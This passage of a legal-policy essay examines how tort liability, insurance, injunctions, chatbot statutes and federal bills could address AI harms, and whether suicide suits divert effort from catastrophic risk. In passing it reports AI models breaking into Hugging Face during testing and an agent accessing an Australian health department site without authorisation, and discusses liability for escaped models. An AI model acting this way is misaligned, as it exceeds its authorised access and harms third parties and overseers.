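*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot. Checking that a lab has made its model trustworthy is much harder than checking that a factory has sprinklers, though independent evaluations could help.

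### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not fully cover nuclear reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee and capped what the industry could owe. Today each reactor's operator carries about $500 million of private cover. If an accident caused greater losses, every operator would contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if that runs out. For serious accidents, operators give up most of their usual defences, so victims need not prove carelessness.

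*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making AI developers strictly liable for defined critical incidents, with nobody else liable and a cap on their liability to keep the risk insurable. It argues that the cap would weaken deterrence only slightly because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays.

That holds for a small company but not for a huge one. If a cap of $20 billion applied to the trillion-dollar company, the $5 billion precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $10 million. A cap is workable for nuclear power because federal regulators license and inspect reactors, so damages are not the operators' only reason to invest in safety. The shared fund would also be harder to build for AI. The nuclear fund can draw on more than ninety reactors in the United States, while five leading AI developers splitting $15 billion would each owe $3 billion.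 They would, however, have a strong reason to monitor one another's safety.

The government could also act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues that this is preferable to Weil's punitive damages because it would probably mean less litigation and clearer signals about which risks to reduce. The paper acknowledges that governments could not be made to pay for an existential catastrophe either.

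### Asking a court to stop the danger

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, avoids both limits because a court can issue one before anyone is injured and it does not depend on the defendant's wealth. Plaintiffs often seek one by alleging a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as health or safety.

The best precedent for acting before harm occurs may be Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services (1981), in which the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste dump and remove the waste. The court accepted that an explosion or leak was highly probable and saw no need to wait for one. One justice added, though the court did not hold, that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe enough. That view would greatly help plaintiffs in AI cases, since few experts would call a catastrophe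 from any single model highly probable.

In September 2026 Florida asked a judge for a temporary injunction that would prevent OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that the motion cites the Hugging Face attack and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department's site. OpenAI answered that it wants policies covering the whole industry. The company had recently paused training of its most capable models, which suggests that a court-ordered pause is feasible but makes it look less urgent.

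On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Novak Jones, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking to Halt Frontier AI Development*). Like LASST, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and they say the companies are creating a public nuisance. Florida's motion was still pending then.

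Both suits have an advantage over Hunt's because they can cite incidents that have already happened. Florida is better placed than the nonprofits, since a state can sue over a public nuisance without showing an injury of its own. Still, a judge reluctant to tell one company how to test a model will be far more reluctant to halt an industry, and courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court made paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to treat the marketing of opioids as a nuisance. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside tests before release, would have a better chance.

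### What lawsuits bring out

Ordinary injury suits can improve safety without any of these remedies because, in the stage called discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. When Minnesota settled its suit against the tobacco industry in 1998, the companies agreed to open tens of millions of pages of internal records to the public. Those records showed how much the companies had known about smoking and addiction, and researchers and regulators have used them ever since.

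AI litigation has begun to have similar effects. Sellers's *It's the "largest theft of labor in human history"* reports that documents from The New York Times' lawsuit have raised a risk issue for insurers. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, an unsealed filing publicly disclosed for the first time how many times ChatGPT had refused the shooter.

The suicide suits will not expose all of an AI company's records. A judge would probably let the Raines see how OpenAI tested GPT-4o's responses to suicidal users, but not how it tested whether the model would help with pathogens. Judges can also keep documents confidential, and the parties may settle before a trial makes them public.

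Companies may respond by writing less down, but a lab with no records of its safety work would struggle to convince a jury that it had been careful. Government agencies can also demand documents without waiting for an injured person to sue. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that the Federal Trade Commission had sent it such a demand, according to Sellers.

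## Statutes on chatbots and what they leave of court-made law

Judges can extend the duty of care only when somebody sues, but legislators can act at any time. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and state lawmakers introduced nearly 100 more chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Most of these laws and bills deal with suicide, children and disclosure. They would do little directly for victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic, but those victims' negligence claims could depend on whether such laws leave ordinary tort law unchanged.

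### How a statute changes court-made law

A statute can affect tort law in four ways.

- **It can set a minimum.** Judges and juries may still demand more. Legislators often make this explicit with a savings clause, a sentence that preserves other legal claims.
- **It can help prove carelessness.** This is negligence per se. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and the breach caused the injury. The law must also have been meant to prevent that kind of injury and to protect people like the victim.
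- **It can become a ceiling in practice.** Obeying a safety law is usually only evidence of care, but a court may treat it as enough. In Ramirez v. Plough (1993), a baby fell gravely ill after his mother, who read only Spanish, gave him aspirin with an English warning. The California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer because regulators required warnings only in English.
- **It can displace tort claims.** A state legislature can abolish a claim, and federal law overrides conflicting state law, including court-made law. Lawyers call the federal version preemption.

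Savings clauses may not preserve every common-law suit they appear to cover. A 1966 federal law provided that meeting federal car-safety standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the US Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a car with no driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. Small differences in wording also matter. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Court held that a ban on state "requirements" for certain medical devices covered injury suits as well as regulations.

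### California's companion chatbot laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". At a minimum, the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law has been in force since January 2026, but it exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so OpenAI might dispute whether it covers ChatGPT.

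The savings clause makes the law's duties "cumulative to the duties, remedies, or obligations imposed under other law", so OpenAI could not argue that SB 243 had replaced negligence law. It could still tell a jury that it had done what the legislature asked, which would be a fairly good argument in a case like the Raines', where the family complains that ChatGPT's referrals to crisis help were not enough. SB 243 therefore supports negligence claims against companies with no protocol and may weaken claims against companies with a minimal one. It is a suicide law and does not address the wider duty, so someone harmed by a pathogen could not rely on it under section 669.

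Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stronger law, "Adam's Law," on September 10, 2026. Its text, reproduced on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 1119* (2026), covers many of the features in the Raines' complaint. From July 2027, companies that let children use their chatbots must turn off persistent memory by default and limit sessions to an hour unless a parent changes the settings. They must also take reasonable measures against excessive flattery and against encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

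Adam's Law is less likely than SB 243 to become a ceiling on companies' duties, because it also requires them to assess the risks to children and reasonably mitigate any they find. A company could follow the listed rules and still breach that requirement. Like SB 243, it has a savings clause. Children, or parents on their behalf, can sue for actual harm, but bereaved parents seeking compensation for their own losses would probably still need a wrongful-death claim based on ordinary tort law. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analysed a version that gave children punitive damages, which the final text does not mention.

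One clause could help people other than the chatbot's users, because it requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to "cause physical or severe emotional harm to others". A person attacked by a child could not sue under the law itself, but could ask a court to presume under section 669 that the company was negligent. The company would answer that the law protects children who use chatbots, as its title suggests. It seems reasonable to read this clause as protecting victims too, since a rule against encouraging violence is hard to explain otherwise.

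### Laws that reach beyond chatbots

California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, is much broader. A company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (GovBuddy, *AB 316*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). But the text does not mention children or chatbots, so it would apply equally to a hospital suing over an escaped AI agent.

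Lawyers disagree slightly about how much AB 316 changes. A supporter's letter published by the University of San Diego (2025) described it as clarifying what even its opponents thought the law should be, while the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". A defendant company can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that this matters because machine-learning systems can behave in ways their developers do not foresee, and courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability.

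Under AB 316, a developer whose model escaped could no longer argue that the model acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. In practice these arguments overlap a lot. AB 316 creates no duty of care, but it has a modest effect on the wider law because it removes the same defense from suicide, misuse and escape cases.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2* (2026), which Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law, applies to social media companies with revenue above $100 million. From 2027, a company that carelessly injures a child will owe three times the child's actual damages or $5,000 per violation up to $1 million, whichever is larger. The legislature based this liability on an existing duty, declaring that section 1714 "already makes every person and corporation, including social media platforms, financially responsible"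 for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2 (Lowenthal)* (2026) likewise calls section 1714 the "baseline standard".

AB 2 probably does not cover ChatGPT, but families suing OpenAI can quote that declaration. The declaration does not bind judges, who decide what existing law means. It also does not settle whether a person injured by a product must prove a defect, which the Gilead case left open. It is still awkward for any technology company asking a California court for an exemption from section 1714. Of the statutes inspired by harm to children, AB 2 gives the clearest support to a general duty.

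California, New York and Illinois have separate laws for developers of the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says they cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, does not settle how to divide liability when an AI system causes harm, as Yao points out. But victims of a catastrophe would have a better chance of using SB 53 under section 669 than any chatbot law, because SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes. The hard part would be proving that the violation caused the injury. A late incident report would rarely cause a death, though a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework might well do so.

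### New York's companion law

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists New York's S-3008C among the first enacted laws on companion chatbots. The law requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. The state attorney general enforces it, and it gives families no right to sue.

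Families could still use S-3008C as evidence, since New York courts generally treat a breach of a state safety statute as negligence per se. That would help only in cases of suicide and self-harm, so the law does not address the wider duty of care. Oregon's SB 1546 instead lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Appalach AI's *Congress Moves on AI Chatbot Safety*, but like New York's law, it concerns harm to users.

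### The GUARD, AI LEAD and KIDS bills

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April 2026 (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime to release a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it solicits minors to commit suicide, imminent violence or homicide. Federal and state attorneys general would enforce the ban, and families would get no new right to sue.

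Section 7(e) of the GUARD Act, as published by the U.S. Congress, preserves any state law that is "at least as protective of users of artificial intelligence chatbots". A negligence ruling for a user's family easily fits that description. A duty to strangers fits less well because strangers are not users, but nothing else in the bill would clearly displace it. The act would therefore leave the wider duty mostly untouched. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, wants Congress to override inconsistent state regulation and give a safe harbor to developers that take reasonable safety measures. If that safe harbor covered negligence suits, it would stop courts from developing the duty further for chatbots.

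The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would answer a question that divides the families and OpenAI, which is whether an AI system is a product. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a "covered product" as "an artificial intelligence system". According to the committee's one-page summary, attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* reads the bill as also closing off arguments for section 230 immunity.

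The bill's section on developers is headed "Developer Liability for Harm to Business or Consumer", which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of customers. But the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who builds or owns a system for their own use, so a court might apply it to an unreleased model that escaped from a test. Ordinary product law would probably not cover that case. The AI LEAD Act would contribute a great deal to product liability law but almost nothing to negligence law.

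On June 29, 2026, the House passed the KIDS Act, a children's online safety package that includes rules for chatbots. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell thought the Act's language on state law would have prevented the California social media suits. Representative Frank Pallone replied that the language was meant to let states pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care.

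Pallone seems to be right about the version that passed. Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) finds that the bill would override only state laws that conflict with it, and would expressly preserve state tort and product liability law. After *Geier*, that protection is good but not complete. The House also removed a duty of care that the Senate's version would impose on platforms. A defendant might cite the removal as evidence that Congress rejected such a duty, but courts give little weight to what one chamber left out of a bill.

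### Attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one told the Justice Department to challenge some state laws in court and told officials to draft legislation for Congress. It exempted child safety laws from the proposed legislation but not laws about catastrophic risk, so the chatbot statutes were fairly safe.

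A federal law could override state AI laws without affecting tort law. Dean Ball, a policy writer, drafted a statute that would create one national framework for developers while preserving "laws of general applicability", explicitly including the common law. Section 1714 is such a law. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have given developers a conditional shield from liability in return for disclosing information about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

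Some proposals combined an override of state AI laws with a federal duty of care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would have required AI developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Stone, *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators including John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a narrower duty, to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Their draft would also override state AI laws, but they had not published it.

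A federal duty against catastrophe could leave victims worse off, even though it resembles what the chatbot suits might eventually produce. If only the government could enforce the duty, and if courts read "state AI laws" as broadly as the Supreme Court read "requirements" in Riegel, people injured by an attack might lose their negligence claims and get nothing in return. Five days after the first reports of the draft, a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to set a "strong floor" and let states add regulations. The coalition would have done better to ask for explicit protection of tort suits, like that in the KIDS Act.

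### The late-2026 bills on advanced AI

By December the politics had shifted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main method | Likely effect on a negligence suit |
|---|---|---|
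| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, without binding federal safety standards | Evaluators' reports could show what a company knew |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before release | A company would cite the approval as evidence of care |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet federal standards | Breaking a standard would help prove carelessness, and meeting it would help the defense |

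Regulatory approval should not defeat a negligence claim unless Congress says it does. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost an arm sue a drug company over a warning label that federal regulators had approved. The device maker in Riegel won because Congress had included an express override of state law in the statute on medical devices.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This is the closest any of these bills comes to covering loss of control. A company like Hugging Face might not have to prove carelessness, and it could avoid the economic loss rule if the final wording covered financial losses. The provision would help victims of a misuse attack much less, because a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is doing what its user intended. The developer would argue that this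 help was not an "unintended action," though victims could reply that the developer never intended it.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a model state bill that would avoid this dispute by making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims could recover "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". According to the institute's summary, the bill would not displace existing claims. A second model bill takes a more familiar approach, listing factors for courts to consider in deciding whether a frontier model is defective, such as human control mechanisms and testing before release.

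These federal bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The courts handling the ChatGPT cases may therefore rule on a duty of care before Congress acts.

### The European directive

The European Union has done more than Congress to settle whether software is a product. Directive 2024/2853 classifies it as one, and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Courts can presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, and in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and Axios expects it to make it easier to get compensation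 for harm from defective commercial AI software.

Under the directive, a company also cannot reduce its liability to an injured person because a third party's act contributed to the harm. That would help victims of misuse if they could first prove that the model was defective. However, only individuals can claim, so a business like Hugging Face could not, and the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

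The directive could also stop national courts from going further on defects, because member states may not adopt stricter or looser rules in the area it covers. The EU's previous product liability directive had that effect in 2002, when the EU's Court of Justice held that a Spanish woman infected by a blood transfusion could not rely on an older Spanish law that was more generous to consumers. The directive leaves negligence claims to national law. The European Commission proposed a companion directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. European courts therefore have a firm rule on defective AI products but little new guidance on a general duty of care.

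### Guns and vaccines

The best evidence that a statute can stop tort law from growing comes from two industries that Congress protected. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun. Congress passed it after several years of suits by cities and shooting victims.

Ileto v. Glock shows the act's effect on California law. In 1999 a gunman wounded five people at a Jewish community centre in Los Angeles and then killed a postal worker, Joseph Ileto. The Ninth Circuit let negligence and nuisance claims against Glock proceed in 2003, but in 2009 it upheld their dismissal because of the new act. The victims had argued that their case fell within an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on selling guns, since Glock had violated California's general tort statutes,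 including section 1714. The court rejected this reading, saying it would bring back the suits that Congress had meant to stop.

The act left some room for suits. In 2019, Connecticut's Supreme Court let families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sue Remington over its marketing, and they settled for $73 million in 2022. But the families relied on a state law against unfair trade practices, not on a general duty of care. The act may also have blocked fewer suits than it seems to have, because courts had already rejected many such claims, as in Hamilton v. Beretta.

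The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 offered victims more. Congress passed it after suits over the whooping cough vaccine had risen from nine in 1978–1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s and two of the three American manufacturers had left the market. The act created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that has paid out more than $5 billion without requiring proof of fault. In return, manufacturers are not liable for "unavoidable" side effects if the vaccine was properly made and carried proper warnings.

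Courts disagreed for years about whether the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 still let plaintiffs argue that a safer design would have avoided a vaccine's side effect. In Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011), the Supreme Court interpreted an ambiguous phrase in the act, by then 25 years old, as barring all design-defect claims against vaccine makers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that nobody would now make sure that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances.

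Congress wrote both acts to limit liability, while California's SB 243 and Adam's Law create new claims and preserve old ones. The histories of the two acts are more useful as evidence of the legal protections AI companies might seek if the suits start to threaten their business. A compensation fund like the vaccine program could be a reasonable replacement for lawsuits over suicides, but it would also end the litigation most likely to produce a ruling on duty of care.

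### Cars and bars

Cars are a better comparison for the existing chatbot statutes, because Congress regulated them without shielding manufacturers. In Larsen v. General Motors (1968), a head-on collision drove a steering column into the driver's head. GM argued that it had no duty to design cars for crashes, because crashing is not a car's intended use. The Eighth Circuit disagreed, and described the car-safety law Congress had passed two years earlier as supplementary to negligence and product law. Another federal appeals court, which had sided with GM in 1966, reversed its position in 1977. The statute did not cause this expansion of the duty, but its savings clause helped the Eighth Circuit explain why the statute did not prevent it.

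California's alcohol law shows how statutes can first help courts create a duty and later stop them from expanding it. The owner of a mountain lodge served a customer until after five in the morning, and the customer drove away drunk and injured another motorist. In Vesely v. Sager (1971), the California Supreme Court let the motorist sue the owner. The court relied on a criminal law against serving obviously drunk people. That law gave nobody a right to sue, but the court held that it protected the public as well as drinkers. Victims of a chatbot user's violence would want a court to read the clause in Adam's Law about harm to others in the same way.

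In 1978 the California legislature overruled Vesely by amending section 1714. With an exception for minors, the section now treats drinking alcohol, rather than serving it, as the legal cause of injuries a drunk person inflicts. If a California court held that OpenAI owed a duty to strangers whom its users attack, AI companies could ask the legislature for a similar amendment about chatbots and their users.

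## Whether lawsuits over consumer harm draw effort away from catastrophic risk

The chatbot suits have pushed companies and legislators to work on suicide prevention and children's safety. People who worry more about engineered pathogens or escaped AI systems could reasonably ask whether this work takes effort away from preventing those dangers.

The complaint is usually that talk of catastrophic risk draws effort away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether each effect alleged in that complaint is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

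The reverse claim, that the suits draw effort away from catastrophic risk, has to meet the same standard. It is true only if companies, the public or legislators do less about that risk than they would have done without the suits. Evidence that they now do more about suicide does not show this.

### Company staff and money

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 and the Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. Both companies soon changed their products.

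| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | A pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline if they typed certain phrases, and a notice after an hour's use |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | Character.AI | Weekly activity reports for parents |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts to parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress |
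| November 2025 | Character.AI | An end to open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter settings |

The companies also faced pressure outside the courts. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children, and Garcia and other parents testified in the Senate. But the Raines' suit probably played a part in OpenAI's parental controls, which the company announced a week after they sued.

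None of these changes would stop an adult from getting help with a weapon. It is hard to say whether they took people or money from work that would, because AI companies do not publish how they divide their safety staff between everyday and catastrophic harms. OpenAI's best-known cut to long-term safety work came before any of the wrongful-death suits. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people and was supposed to receive the 20% of computing power that Tamlyn Hunt later sued over. Competition with other labs is a more likely explanation for that decision than fear of wrongful-death suits.

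Economic theory still gives a good reason to expect some diversion. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding a worker for one task can reduce effort on another that is harder to measure. Teachers paid for test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. Tort law gives AI companies similarly uneven incentives. A company may have to pay for a suicide within a few years, while the damages from a pandemic would exceed anything it could pay. But Holmström and Milgrom's result depends on whether the tasks compete, because if work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the first helps both.

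Much of the work on consumer harm probably does not draw effort away from catastrophic risk. A virologist who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen would not otherwise be designing parental controls. The overlap is greatest among the people who review flagged conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is surely far more than the number planning a mass attack. If OpenAI sent more of those conversations to the small review team that the Pulitzer Center described, without hiring anyone, a report about weapons could wait longer for review.

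The suits could also make OpenAI hire more reviewers and build better alerts, which would help with both consumer harm and catastrophic risk. When Sam Altman advertised in December 2025 for a head of OpenAI's work on severe risks, he mentioned its models' effect on mental health as well as their growing hacking skills. Including mental health could bring the team more resources or add to its workload.

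### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best experiments on distraction. They were three preregistered online surveys, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 British people in the second. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

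In the first and third surveys, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first survey and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

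One result did point towards distraction. In the second survey, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third survey.

These experiments test the reverse of the claim about the lawsuits. They show that reading about extinction does little to reduce concern about present harms, but reading about a teenager's suicide might still reduce concern about extinction. Data from the group that read about immediate harms are public and could help answer that question, but the article analyzes only whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The immediate harms in the experiments were also ones like bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and the last survey took place four months before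 Garcia sued.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to argue that one concern about AI generally reinforces another. That is plausible, but individuals' worries are only part of the matter. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open whether one kind of risk can draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from another.

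*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence from campaigners, who tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans two months after the Raines sued. Each participant saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the public may respond better to warnings about catastrophic misuse than to warnings about extinction.

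In focus groups, people repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. The researchers also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of the suicides spread in late August 2025, even though prominent scientists had warned of extinction in 2023. If that is right, there was little public attention for the suicide stories to divert from catastrophic risk, and most of the interest they created was new.

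This argument seems broadly right, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile, and two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigns to lead with everyday harms. Their method also makes the messages compete, so it measures which ones people prefer, not whether concern about children raises or lowers concern about extinction.

Even if the lawsuits bring new attention to AI risk, that attention may go to the wrong risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The one closest to the chatbot suits, overreliance and unsafe use, came eighth when experts chose their top three concerns but 20th when specialists rated severity. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common top concern, also ranked near the top for severity. A government that took its priorities from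 the lawsuits would therefore start with a risk that specialists rated less severe than most.

### Consumer-protection powers and escaped AI systems

Officials who enforce consumer law have moved from chatbots to larger dangers fairly quickly. A coalition of state attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). After the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve records of the attack, earlier intrusions and any internal complaints about testing. They also told it to stop testing its models' most advanced hacking skills until it could show that the testing was safe.

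Alabama went further three weeks later. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which usually covers how businesses treat customers. It orders OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing and produce the related documents.

The FTC followed in October by sending OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency was looking for possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Less than two weeks later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs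 testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has said that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC's powers may be poorly suited to escaped AI systems. The agency can act against deceptive practices and against unfair ones that cause substantial injury to consumers. In FTC v. Wyndham (2015), a federal appeals court let it sue a hotel company whose weak computer security had exposed guests' payment details. Those guests were Wyndham's customers, while Hugging Face was the victim of a test unrelated to anything it had bought from OpenAI. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI had misled its customers about how safely it tests its models.

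The investigations are good evidence that work on consumer harm has not displaced work on larger risks, but weaker evidence that the chatbot suits led to that work. The attorneys general would probably have gotten involved anyway after an AI system hacked another company. Florida is the clearest case of a chatbot suit leading to work on larger risks, because the state was already suing OpenAI when it signed the August letter and later cited the Hugging Face attack in its own case.

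Some of the plaintiffs' lawyers and advisers also have wider aims. Radu Lelutiu, a lawyer on two of the suits that Tech Justice Law announced in October, said the suits showed "the AI arms race must be stopped". Both of his clients are living users, so he was not speaking for the bereaved families. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes how the group advised Garcia's lawyers and helped shape the argument that a race to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, had led Character.AI to neglect safety. But a lawyer's first duty is to the client, and a family offered a good settlement has no obligation to hold out for a ruling that might help slow the race.

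### Trading child safety for a ban on state AI laws

Child safety is one of the few technology issues on which Republicans and Democrats in Congress often agree, which makes it useful for bargaining over other policies. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House offered to support children's online safety bills in return for blocking state AI laws. *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* (Zweifel-Keegan) explains that earlier attempts to override state laws failed because Republicans disagreed among themselves. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat one of those attempts, was now negotiating the package, though her office said it would not override every state law on AI or child safety.

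A deal like this is the most serious way concern about chatbots could set back work on catastrophic risk. The state laws at stake include California's and New York's rules for developers of the most powerful models. Trump's executive order had already exempted child safety laws but not these. Parents' groups could win most of what they wanted while the only binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk disappeared.

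The deal had not gone through by mid-November. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported in June that the deal faced resistance from lawmakers, advocates and officials within the administration. The House then passed the KIDS Act without a broad override of state law. In August a Senate committee approved four competing bills, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and several senators called the House package "toothless". Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reported that supporters still hoped to add online safety measures to the annual defence bill. A broad override of state law would be easy to hide in a late amendment to a must-pass bill.

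Changes that companies make after being sued can also weaken the case for legislation. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposes tying child safety to a ban on state AI laws. But it argues that parents already have a growing set of tools without any new law, and it names OpenAI among the companies that provide them. OpenAI introduced its parental controls only after the Raines sued.

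### Whether narrow laws lead to broader ones

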